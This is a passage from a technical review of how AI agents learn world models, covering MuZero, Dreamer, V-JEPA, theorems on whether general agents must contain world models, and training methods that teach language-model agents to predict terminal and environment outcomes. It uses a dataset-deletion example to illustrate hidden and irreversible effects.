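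None of these targets requires the hidden state to resemble the environment. The paper presents this as a strength, since the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. In Go this freedom does little harm, because what happens on the board matters only through its effect on who wins. On the server, clearing the cache and deleting the dataset lead to the same reward and future prospects, so a model of this kind could give both the same hidden state. Searching further ahead would not help, because the imagined futures would be identical. The hidden state might still keep some trace of the recordings by accident, but nothing in the training would preserve it.

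This also makes the problem hard to repair afterwards by changing U, the agent's measure of how good each outcome is. If its world model doesn't distinguish a server with the recordings from one without them, a new penalty for losing data won't make the agent protect the recordings until the model learns the difference.

### The Dreamer systems

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer systems also convert observations into hidden states, but early versions train those states to reconstruct the observation as well as to predict reward. This encourages the model to retain whatever appears on the screen, rewarded or not. The policy then practises in "imagination". Starting from a real situation, it picks actions, the model predicts the resulting states and rewards for several steps, and training pushes the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. When Dreamer acts in the real environment,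 the policy chooses actions directly, without simulating their consequences before each move as MuZero does. The model's predictions affect those choices only through earlier training.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested the third version of Dreamer in the video game Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires a long series of tools. Dreamer was the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a specially designed sequence of easier tasks, and every agent the team trained found them within 100 million steps. The researchers also tested what happened when the hidden states were no longer shaped by the reward and value predictions, or by the reconstruction of observations, and found that Dreamer relied mainly on reconstruction. These agents, at least, learned more about their environment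 from predicting what they would observe than from predicting reward.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from recorded play, without interacting with the game during training. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds under these conditions, and it substantially outperformed OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, while using a hundredth of the data. It also did better than agents that only imitated the recorded actions. Even plain imitation worked better when it started from the world model's internal representations than from Google's Gemma 3 or from scratch. Learning to predict outcomes therefore seems to have helped in two ways, by giving the imitator a better understanding of the game and by letting the policy try actions inside the world model that the players had not taken.

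But learning offline brings back the problem of the missing phone call. A world model trained on the experts' disk logs would predict that deleted data is always recoverable, and a policy that practised inside it would learn that such deletions are safe. Reconstruction doesn't solve the problem of hidden effects either, because a deletion command that prints nothing gives the model very little to reconstruct.

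### Planning towards a goal without reward

LeCun's proposed architecture, JEPA, has a world model but uses no reward. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), he and colleagues first trained a network to turn video into abstract descriptions, using over a million hours of internet video according to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026). They then froze that network and trained a second, 300-million-parameter network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the description of the next frame from an action and the preceding states. This stage used fewer than 62 hours of robot video.

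To move a robot arm, the system predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the description of a goal image. It carries out the start of that sequence, looks at the new situation and plans again. The survey reports that this worked on real Franka robot arms without task-specific training or reward. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) continues this work with "world-action models" built on the same kind of predictive representation.

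The goal is used only when the robot plans, so the same model can serve many goals, and engineers could in principle add a penalty for knocking things over. But the penalty would work only if the model's abstract description included whatever they want to protect. JEPA deliberately discards unpredictable detail, which is sensible for the exact path of a falling pen, but some details that are hard to predict also matter. A plan that only minimises the distance to a goal image also doesn't account for damage outside the picture.

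### Simulating before each click

Language-model agents can plan with a separate model too. WebDreamer, an agent for websites, uses a language model to propose actions and then a model to predict their results. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reran it with three candidate actions and three simulations of each. Each simulation describes how the page would change and can continue for several simulated steps. A scorer rates each of the nine simulations ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. After these ninety ratings, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

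The forecasts are in words, so a person can read them, unlike MuZero's hidden states. But the scorer rates progress on the task, so an action won't necessarily score lower if its simulation includes lost recordings.

According to the paper's full title, a world model helps little when the agent also has a tutorial. A good tutorial already explains which actions work, so simulation may add little. In the WebDreamer runs, the same 32-billion-parameter model served as policy, simulator and scorer. Simulation made the model use its own predictions, but could not supply facts about the website that it had never learned.

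## Whether success at many tasks proves that an agent has a world model

A model-free agent has no part dedicated to predicting outcomes, but one that succeeds at enough different tasks may have had to learn what its actions do. If that were always true, developers could infer from success alone that an agent has a world model.

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by continually sensing and acting, without any explicit representation of its surroundings. Such an agent finds out what its last action did by looking. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that later model-free agents have largely supported Brooks's view by handling a wide range of tasks. They then set out to prove that a sufficiently general agent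 must still have learned a world model.

Conant and Ashby tried to prove something similar in 1970 with the *good regulator theorem*, usually quoted as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as orderly as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby interpret that policy as the model. But a policy that gives the same command in every state is also deterministic, and it contains no information about what the command does.

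### The 2025 theorem

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next time step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

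The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. Theorem 1 says that if an agent meets this standard for every goal of depth up to n, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

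For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.11 at n = 51. Even for a poor agent with δ = 0.9, the bound falls to about 0.11 if the goals are long enough (n = 451). Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, because training an agent to succeed at long sequences of goals also teaches it the information in a world model.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

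In the proof, a researcher offers the agent bets. Suppose that a command downloads a package from an unreliable server and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. To find this number from the agent's choices, the researcher gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action a first, then run the download five times and get at most k successes, or it can take action b first, then run the download five times and get more than k. The first action commits the agent to one option, so it shows which result the agent treats as more likely.

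| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | b |
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | b |
| 2 | 16.3% | 83.7% | b |
| 3 | 47.2% | 52.8% | b |
| 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% | a |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | a |

An optimal agent switches from b to a at k = 4. The extraction algorithm subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5/5 = 0.7. The estimate isn't usually exact, because five attempts allow only a few possible values. An agent with δ = 0.2 could switch one step early, because 47.2 per cent is more than four-fifths of 52.8 per cent. The estimate would then be 0.5.

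Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for running the command in the right state and one for getting the specified result. The opening bet adds one more step, so five attempts make a goal of depth 11 and 25 attempts make one of depth 51. The theorem is stated for every goal up to depth n, but the proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small set of these bets for each transition.

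Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the algorithm on agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and the agents learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth up to 600, the average error was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most.

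This suggests that the method can work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a transition model and plan with it. The algorithm recovered that model using only the agents' choices, but the experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained on reward alone would learn one.

### Short horizons, rare events and actions that cannot be undone

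Theorem 2 is about agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, an observer may learn nothing from its choices about how likely any transition is, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal. If all its actions are equally likely to work, every choice is optimal, whether they work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

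Long goals don't guarantee knowledge of rare events either. Suppose a command crashes a server once in every 1,000 uses, so that a company running it 100,000 times would expect 100 crashes. For δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the bound on the error is about 0.0067, almost seven times the true probability, so an agent could think a crash is impossible and still be well within the bound. In 25 uses, the chance of no crash is 97.5 per cent, so the best bet is "at most k" for every k. The agent would make the same bets if it believed that the command crashes the server 2 per cent of the time. Reducing the bound to half the true probability would take goals of depth about 8,900. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance may learn only the more common transitions.

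Irreversible actions are a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes that the agent can always get back to any earlier state. An agent can retry a download 25 times, but it can't recover the only copy of the sensor recordings after deleting it, so the theorem doesn't cover the disk-space example. Richens and colleagues hope that extracted world models will make capable agents safer, since the models become more accurate as the agents improve. That may help with common, repeatable actions, but the theorem guarantees little about a model's accuracy for rare disasters and nothing for permanent ones.

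### When the environment changes

Agents may also have to adapt when the environment itself works differently. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved an earlier theorem about this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, from what it observes, and its score depends on the decision and the facts. The theorem concerns what the agent would decide after various interventions on the environment.

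Suppose an illness causes fever, and a hospital gives every patient a drug that lowers their temperature. Temperature becomes a worse guide to who is ill, but the number of ill people stays the same. If the fever caused the illness instead, the drug would prevent some cases. The original patient records might fit both explanations equally well. A diagnostic agent that adjusts correctly to this change and many others like it must therefore have learned the direction of causation.

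Richens and Everitt extract this knowledge by mixing interventions in different proportions and finding the proportions at which the agent's decision changes. If the agent is optimal, these switching points identify both the causal connections and their probabilities in almost all environments. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, errors in the extracted model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak connections. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such interventions.

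The 2024 theorem covers only facts that influence the agent's score, and it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change those facts. That assumption holds for diagnosing a patient, which doesn't alter whether the patient is ill, but not for deleting a file, which changes the disk. So the 2024 theorem is about understanding how the environment works, and only the 2025 theorem is about the effects of the agent's own actions. Still, an agent needs to know more to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition function is enough for any goal in a fixed environment but generally doesn't determine which of two simultaneous facts causes the other.

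### Average success, random choices and hidden states

Language-model agents don't meet the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. They fail some tasks completely, sample their tokens at random and see only what the terminal prints. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and allows for random policies and environments the agent can't fully observe.

Nayebi's construction also uses bets. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. Let p be the probability of the result, let m be the distance between p and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its *regret* δ is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance:

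δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If a result has an 80 per cent chance of happening, an agent's regret is 0.75 times the share of the time it makes the worse bet, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 makes the worse bet 4 per cent of the time. If the chance is 55 per cent, the same regret lets it make the worse bet 16.5 per cent of the time, because a wrong bet adds little regret when the result is nearly a coin flip. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most of the results that are easy to predict, but it can still be wrong about a few of them. In a set of 1,000 equally weighted tests, always betting wrongly on one ruinous command adds at most 0.001 to the average regret.

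When the agent sees the full state, one can use such bets to estimate the transition function, even if the agent's choices are random. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, this gives P(s′|s, do(a)), the effect of taking the action. It doesn't generally give counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, suppose two download servers each work half the time. They might always fail together, or one might always work when the other fails. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but after a failed download, the other server would have worked only in the second case.

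If part of the state is hidden, a simple bet shows only whether the agent treats a result as more likely than not. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test. To find the actual probability, he lets the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.0225, or a typical error of at most 0.15.

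Nayebi also proves that an agent's memory must distinguish between past events that call for opposite, confident bets. In the disk-space example, clearing the cache and deleting the dataset both print nothing, so the agent's latest observation is the same either way. If it later has to bet on whether the recordings will open, it must remember which folder it deleted. But if none of the tests involves the recordings, it can forget this without penalty.

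*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original extraction method to random policies and hidden states, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two branches by flipping a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. Oddly, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true state, which the agent can reach without seeing it, and that there is no time limit. The method extracts knowledge only from the agent's first choice, after which the agent can satisfy the goal as well as possible by acting at random until it has made all the required attempts.

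If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing useful could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. This makes the theorem harder to apply to working agents, which have deadlines and usually get their instructions and feedback in terms of things they can observe.

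### Agents that are good at some things

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth. They consider deterministic agents that choose from the current state and goal without using their history. If such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate on some longer goal. Theorem 1 would yield an arbitrarily accurate model if δ stayed fixed while n grew without limit, but this agent can't keep δ fixed. The result is consistent with the theorem for a fixed n, but it makes the guarantee less useful for real agents.

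Their second result is that, for any set of goals at which the agent does badly, one can construct a false transition function under which the same behaviour would count as competent. For instance, an agent that keeps deleting datasets with no backup would look sensible in a world where the backups exist. So its behaviour doesn't show whether it has the wrong model or has planned badly with the right one.

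Richens and colleagues' paper contains a partial reply. Their proof uses only a limited set of bets, and their experiment recovered good estimates from agents that failed at some goals. Nayebi's use of averages also allows for uneven ability. But an average doesn't show which transitions the agent has learned, which a developer needs to know to tell whether the agent understands a particular command.

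Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore propose to certify transitions one at a time. They use bets whose best odds depend only on the transition being tested, then check the agent's choices against the true probability. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent planned nearly optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. They also prove a tighter error bound for certified transitions than Theorem 1 gives when δ is small. With goals of depth 100, their bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under Theorem 1.

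Certification requires a good independent estimate of the true probability, for instance from a simulator or logs. Getting one is feasible for a download, but nobody should run a destructive command repeatedly on real servers to find out what it does. The certificate also depends on the agent doing well at the test goals, so an agent that knew a command's effects but planned badly could fail to get one.

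### Having the information and using it

Even if an agent meets all the conditions, the theorem shows only that an outsider can recover the transition probabilities from its policy. An agent could be just an enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal. The extraction algorithm would work on this table just as well as on an agent that plans. Yet looking up an action in the table involves no prediction of, say, the result of a download, and the table would be no help with a kind of goal that its makers had left out.

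Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The same algorithm can also recover the agent's own model, including its false beliefs, if one assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But this assumes the connection between prediction and choice that one might want to establish. Testing that connection takes other evidence, such as experiments on the network's internals.

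Brooks can therefore keep his claim that agents don't need explicit representations, because a policy can encode transition probabilities without a separate part that represents them. But he can't easily maintain that an agent could become competent at these long goals without learning those probabilities in some form. His case is strongest when an agent can act, look at the result and correct itself. In the bets, the agent must commit before it has seen anything, as it must when it deletes a dataset.

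Everyday tasks are a poor substitute for the bets because they don't require a terminal agent to bet on what each command will do. The agent can succeed often by relying on a few familiar commands, and those choices require little knowledge of the others. The theorems therefore don't conflict with Shrivastava and colleagues' finding that agents can become more successful without predicting the terminal much better.

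## Learning to predict outcomes before reward training

Everyday tasks do little to teach an agent what its commands do, so some developers now train for this directly. They use the environment's responses, which imitation learning and standard reward training usually leave out of the loss. Often they add a stage before reward training, which they call *mid-training*, in which the model learns to predict the results of actions. The agent then begins trial and error with some idea of what its actions will do.

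### Trying what the expert did not do

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with expert demonstrations and add the results of other actions. They focus mainly on environments without a dependable reward. For instance, a web form may seem to go through without any sign of whether the agent filled it in correctly.

For every situation s in the demonstrations, the model proposes K actions that differ from the expert's. Software executes each one from that same situation and records the resulting state s′ without scoring it. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the demonstrations contained 21,031 steps. For each step, the researchers drew eight alternatives at random from the list of permitted actions instead of asking the model to propose them. Together with the expert's own actions, these gave 189,279 records. In TravelPlanner, a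 test of planning trips, they executed every valid action, and 45 demonstrations yielded over 70,000 records.

One use of these records is *implicit world modelling*. The model reads the situation and the action, then learns to predict the result by minimising

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all the records. Since s′ is text, this is ordinary next-token training with the loss on the environment's reply instead of on the action. After one pass through the records, the model trains on the expert's actions as in normal imitation learning. The same weights do both jobs, so there is no separate simulator, and the finished agent doesn't have to write out a forecast before it acts.

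The other use is *self-reflection*. The model sees the expert's action a*, the alternatives and the results of all of them, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the action from the situation alone:

L = −Σ log p(c, a* | s).

In one example, a shopper has a $20 budget. The expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and the model's alternative is a $30 red shirt. The explanation is that the red shirt costs too much.

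In the disk-space example, the model might propose deleting the dataset. Running that command on a copy of the server would add the case missing from the demonstrations. But each record covers only the immediate result, and the terminal's output doesn't show the loss. The record would also need to list the folders left on the disk or show that the recordings no longer open.

Self-reflection also has a weakness, because the prompt tells the model which action the expert took and asks it to justify that action. If the logs omit the experts' phone call about a backup, for example, the model would have to invent a reason for deleting the dataset.

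### Gains in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They allowed each method the same number of training steps as plain imitation. The table gives the range across the three models, with imitation scores in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Environment | Imitation alone | Gain from prediction | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
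| WebShop (online shop) | 41.8 to 51.6 | 4.6 to 18.4 | 10.6 to 10.9 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 16.7 to 19.4 | 5.5 to 8.9 | 12.8 to 15.0 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 78.1 to 80.5 | 4.7 to 5.5 | 3.9 to 7.8 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory) | 51.6 to 54.7 | 2.3 to 5.5 | 3.9 to 13.3 |
| BFCLv3 (programming tools) | 16.0 to 26.7 | 2.6 to 4.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 24.3 to 35.9 | 1.8 to 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.8 |
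| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 38.0 to 41.0 | 0.9 to 3.3 | 0.6 to 2.1 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.2 to 6.1 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 3.6 |

Both methods beat imitation in every case, though some of the differences are small. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so a rise from 4.9 to 8.5 per cent means 14 completed tasks instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues think prediction helps most where the environment responds in regular ways, as the shop does. Reflection helps more when the agent has to satisfy several constraints at once, such as a travel budget and a minimum stay.

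The gains also carried over to tasks unlike those in training, but unevenly. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, prediction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3 to 78.1 per cent, a much larger gain than on familiar ones. Reflection raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unfamiliar BFCLv3 tasks by only 0.7 points.

Early experience also left the models better prepared for reward training. The researchers ran GRPO in three of the environments, with the same settings for every starting point. In WebShop, models that began with imitation reached between 80.5 and 84.4 per cent, those that began with prediction reached 91.4 to 92.2 per cent, and those that began with reflection all reached 89.8 per cent. With reward training alone, the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8 per cent, presumably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. Zhang and colleagues write that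 the advantage of early experience never reverses. This holds for the overall scores, but the 7-billion-parameter model that started from imitation finished ahead on two of the four question sets in SearchQA.

Early experience can also replace some of the demonstrations. In WebShop, early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation learning with all of them. Prediction generally improved with more alternative actions per situation, while reflection worked best with two to four. When there are many alternatives, some also lead to success, and the model has to explain why the expert's choice was better even though it may not have been.

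### Explanations and preferences without outcomes

These gains could come from the extra text or the extra actions, with the outcomes contributing little. Zhang and colleagues tested two alternatives on the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation with explanations written without seeing outcomes | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Preference training | 53.1 | 82.8 |
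| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |
| Implicit world modelling | 58.6 | 85.9 |

Training on explanations hurt performance when the model wrote them without seeing the outcomes of alternative actions. The researchers suggest that such explanations can contain invented facts, which the model then learns. The result is good evidence that merely adding reasoning to demonstrations isn't enough, although the comparison isn't perfectly matched because these explanations also left out the alternative actions.

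The preference training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the expert's action more likely relative to a rejected one. The rejected actions were the same alternatives used in early experience, but without their results. DPO gained less than early experience, and training collapsed within tens of steps in both environments, so the table gives its best scores before the collapse. Knowing what an action did therefore seems more useful than knowing only that it was labeled worse. The collapse is harder to interpret, because different settings might have prevented it and some of the rejected actions may have been good.

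### Rewarding a prediction for its meaning

Word-for-word prediction wastes training on wording that has no bearing on what the agent should do. Suppose the environment returns, "On the side table you see a mug and a tomato." A model that predicts the right objects but a different sentence will give this text a low probability, so training will push the model to match the phrasing.

In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), Yu and colleagues instead reward predictions that mean the same as the real reply. Their method, RWML, needs no expert. The model attempts tasks, and software stores every step as a history, an action and the state that followed. In training, the model reads the history and action, reasons about what will happen and writes a prediction ŝ′. A separate embedding model E then turns the prediction and the real state into lists of numbers, which are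 similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between them is

d = 1 − cos(E(ŝ′), E(s′)).

The reward is 1 if d is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold in ALFWorld is 0.2, so a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.85 earns the reward and one with 0.75 does not. GRPO then reinforces the accurate predictions and the reasoning that led to them. Failed runs are useful too, because an accurate prediction earns the reward even if the run it came from failed.

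Yu and colleagues tested RWML on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model and on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are average success rates over three runs, in per cent:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Word-for-word prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Word-for-word prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
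| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| Imitation | 82.5 | 43.7 |
| Early Experience, prediction | 83.1 | 43.3 |
| Early Experience, reflection | 83.3 | 45.0 |

RWML improved the models' choices even though it never rewarded them for completing a task. As a control, the researchers trained on the same data but rewarded only a correctly formatted answer. The control scored 15.1 per cent on ALFWorld and 32.2 per cent on τ²-Bench, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. RWML also reduced the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench from 24.9 to 8.8 per cent. On ALFWorld, however, RWML alone produced a much smaller gain than task reward, so learning to predict outcomes does not replace practising the task.

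Word-for-word prediction made both models worse at acting. It also damaged other abilities more than RWML did. On a test of general knowledge, the ALFWorld model's score fell from 77.3 to 67.2 per cent after word-for-word prediction, and to 74.9 per cent after RWML. Part of the cause may be that the recorded states include no reasoning to copy, so the model learned to answer without reasoning first, but the researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also used word-for-word prediction, but they followed it with imitation, which gave the model practice at choosing actions again.

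The rerun of Early Experience had less encouraging results than the original. Adding prediction to imitation training raised the score by 0.6 points on ALFWorld and lowered it by 0.4 on τ²-Bench. Adding reflection instead raised the scores by 0.8 and 1.3 points, respectively. All four differences are within the variation between runs, though reflection added 4.7 points on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The new imitation baseline was stronger than the original, which may have left less room for improvement. Yu and colleagues also found that their 7-billion-parameter model couldn't consistently write coherent reflections, so they had GPT-4o write them, or GPT-4.1 for τ²-Bench. Self-reflection may therefore be harder to apply with a small model's own explanations than the original results suggest.

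### When similar texts hide an important difference

RWML depends on the embedding model to detect important differences between the predicted and actual results of an action. In one example, the agent has to put a knife on a side table. The trained model predicts that if the agent goes to a countertop, it will find a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually holds two butter knives and several other objects, but nothing labelled "knife". Yu and colleagues present the prediction as capturing the meaning without the exact labels, but it is wrong about the object the agent needs.

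To check for such errors, the researchers asked two people to judge held-out predictions without knowing which model had written them. A prediction counted as correct only if it contained all the information critical to the task. Accuracy rose from 11 to 67 per cent on ALFWorld and from 13 to 61 per cent on τ²-Bench. These results confirmed that the models had improved, although the automatic reward had somewhat overestimated the trained models' accuracy, at about 76 and 74 per cent.

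Embeddings also work poorly for structured replies from tools, because one missing field may hardly change the distance between two embeddings. The researchers instead measured the overlap in wording for those replies. To prevent the model from memorising customers' details, they also replaced these with descriptions of the data type. The model could still learn that a lookup returns a name and an account number.

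Other rewards led to worse results. When a large language model graded the predictions on ALFWorld, the success rate was 14.5 per cent with pass-or-fail grades and 3.6 per cent with partial credit. The grader sometimes approved predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment.

The quality of the model's own runs also affects the results. On ALFWorld, about 43 per cent of the model's actions were invalid. RWML normally discards most of the examples that are easy to predict, and without this filter success fell to 2.9 per cent. Removing the filter reduced success much less when the researchers used scripted runs with no invalid actions.

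Terminal agents remain a harder case. In a preliminary test on Terminal-Bench, RWML raised success from 3.1 to 5.6 per cent and reduced tool-call errors from 41.8 to 31.6 per cent. Long replies were a problem, so the researchers kept only the first and last 50 tokens, which would remove a warning in the middle from the training data.

### Learning from running programs

The state of a running program is easier to record. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. The model's mid-training data included records from a Python interpreter and from Docker containers, which are isolated environments where an agent can run commands and see the results. The aim was to improve the model's understanding of code beyond what it could learn from program text alone.

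An execution trace records how a program's variables change as it runs. If one line sets a variable to 3 and the next doubles it, the program may print nothing, but the trace shows that the value is now 6. Each line is an action, and the new values are part of the next state, so a model trained on traces can learn effects that don't appear in terminal output. The interpreter generates traces automatically and exactly, so no expert has to label them. But a trace of variables won't show that a program has deleted a file unless the developers also record changes to the disk.

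After mid-training, the model went through extensive reward training in coding, mathematics and software engineering, so its final scores reflect both kinds of training. Meta has released the model's weights from earlier stages, so other researchers can compare them.

### Practising the rules of a game

*Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models in puzzles such as Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets. The models had trouble even reading the boards. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 164 on Sokoban boards, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 164 equally likely options, although each square contains one of only seven symbols. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets reduced the perplexity to about 20.

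In the method, called SPA, the model plays the game. Before each move, it writes down the current board and predicts the next one. Software replaces both with the true boards. The model then trains on the corrected text and its own moves to minimise the *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability it gives to each token. After that, it goes through reward training with PPO.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
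|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| Reward, with coordinates | 52.7 | 27.6 |
| SPA, then reward, with coordinates | 59.8 | 70.9 |

Most of the improvement in Sokoban came from the coordinates, but in FrozenLake, where the player must cross the ice without falling into a hole, nearly all of it came from SPA. Models trained with the full method also found a wider range of solutions. In Sokoban, reward training alone reduced the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 47.3 to 34.0 per cent, whereas the full method raised it to 69.5 per cent.

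The extra stage needed accurate states to help. It brought no improvement when Chen and colleagues excluded the boards from the training loss. When they left the model's own guesses uncorrected, Sokoban success fell to 39.2 per cent, well below the result with coordinates alone. Success was also lower with less training, at 29.2 per cent after one pass through the data and 59.8 per cent after five.

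Replacing the model's moves with random ones reduced success to 20.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model needs to explore sensibly. But the training loss included the moves, so this version also taught the model to play at random. Random alternatives did no such damage in Early Experience's ALFWorld data, where the model learned only to predict their results.

The models' learning was specific to the game they trained on. Training on a small FrozenLake board helped with a larger one, but an agent trained on Sokoban scored 15.9 per cent on FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues also report that training is fragile when the same move can have different results.

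### Data, cost and missing cases

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes methods that leave learned predictions implicit in the weights from those that have the agent write predictions before acting. Implicit world modelling takes less compute when the agent runs because it adds no text. SPA's forecasts take longer to produce, but a person can read them and compare them with what happened. *EnvACE* (2026) also has the agent simulate the environment's responses, but it trains this skill on task success.

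The methods need different things from the environment:

| Method | Main requirement | How the model gets its feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Early Experience | Demonstrations, and a way to try several actions from the same situation | The text of the result, or an explanation based on it |
| RWML | The model's own runs and an embedding model | Similarity in meaning to the real result |
| Code World Model | Programs and containers that can run at scale | Recorded program states and command results |
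| SPA | A game that reports its true state | The exact current and next states |

Trying several actions from the same situation is easy in a simulated shop, where clicking "buy now" doesn't place a real order, as it would on a real website, and the software can return to the earlier situation. RWML doesn't need to try alternatives because it records only what happened in ordinary runs, but those runs still need a safe environment. Prediction training can reuse the records without running the environment again. Reward training has to keep generating new runs, which took an average of 28 hours on two high-end processors for ALFWorld and five days on eight for τ²-Bench.

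Rare mistakes are hard to cover with any of these methods. Yu and colleagues warn that a model's own runs may contain few unusual failures. Early Experience tries more actions, but if a model proposes a destructive command once in 1,000 attempts, five proposals will miss it 99.5 per cent of the time. Trying every valid action, as in TravelPlanner, would solve this, but it is impossible in a terminal, which has no finite list of commands. Developers could add destructive commands themselves and run them on disposable copies of a server, as long as they recorded what the commands destroyed.

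Another problem with a separate stage is that it ends before the agent has finished changing. Reward training can take the agent into situations that the earlier records don't contain. ECHO and the co-training method of Lu, Lin and colleagues address this by training the model to predict outcomes during reward training as well.

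## Learning to predict outcomes during reward training

ECHO (Environment Cross-entropy Hybrid Objective), which Microsoft Research published in May 2026, trains an agent to predict the terminal's output throughout reward training. The agent learns from its own latest rollouts, so when it starts running new commands, it also trains on predicting their output.

### One ECHO update

An update begins like one in GRPO, with 16 scored attempts at a task. The network then processes each transcript in a single forward pass, which gives a probability for every token, including those the terminal printed. GRPO uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Shrivastava and colleagues use the terminal's tokens as well, and minimise

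L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env.

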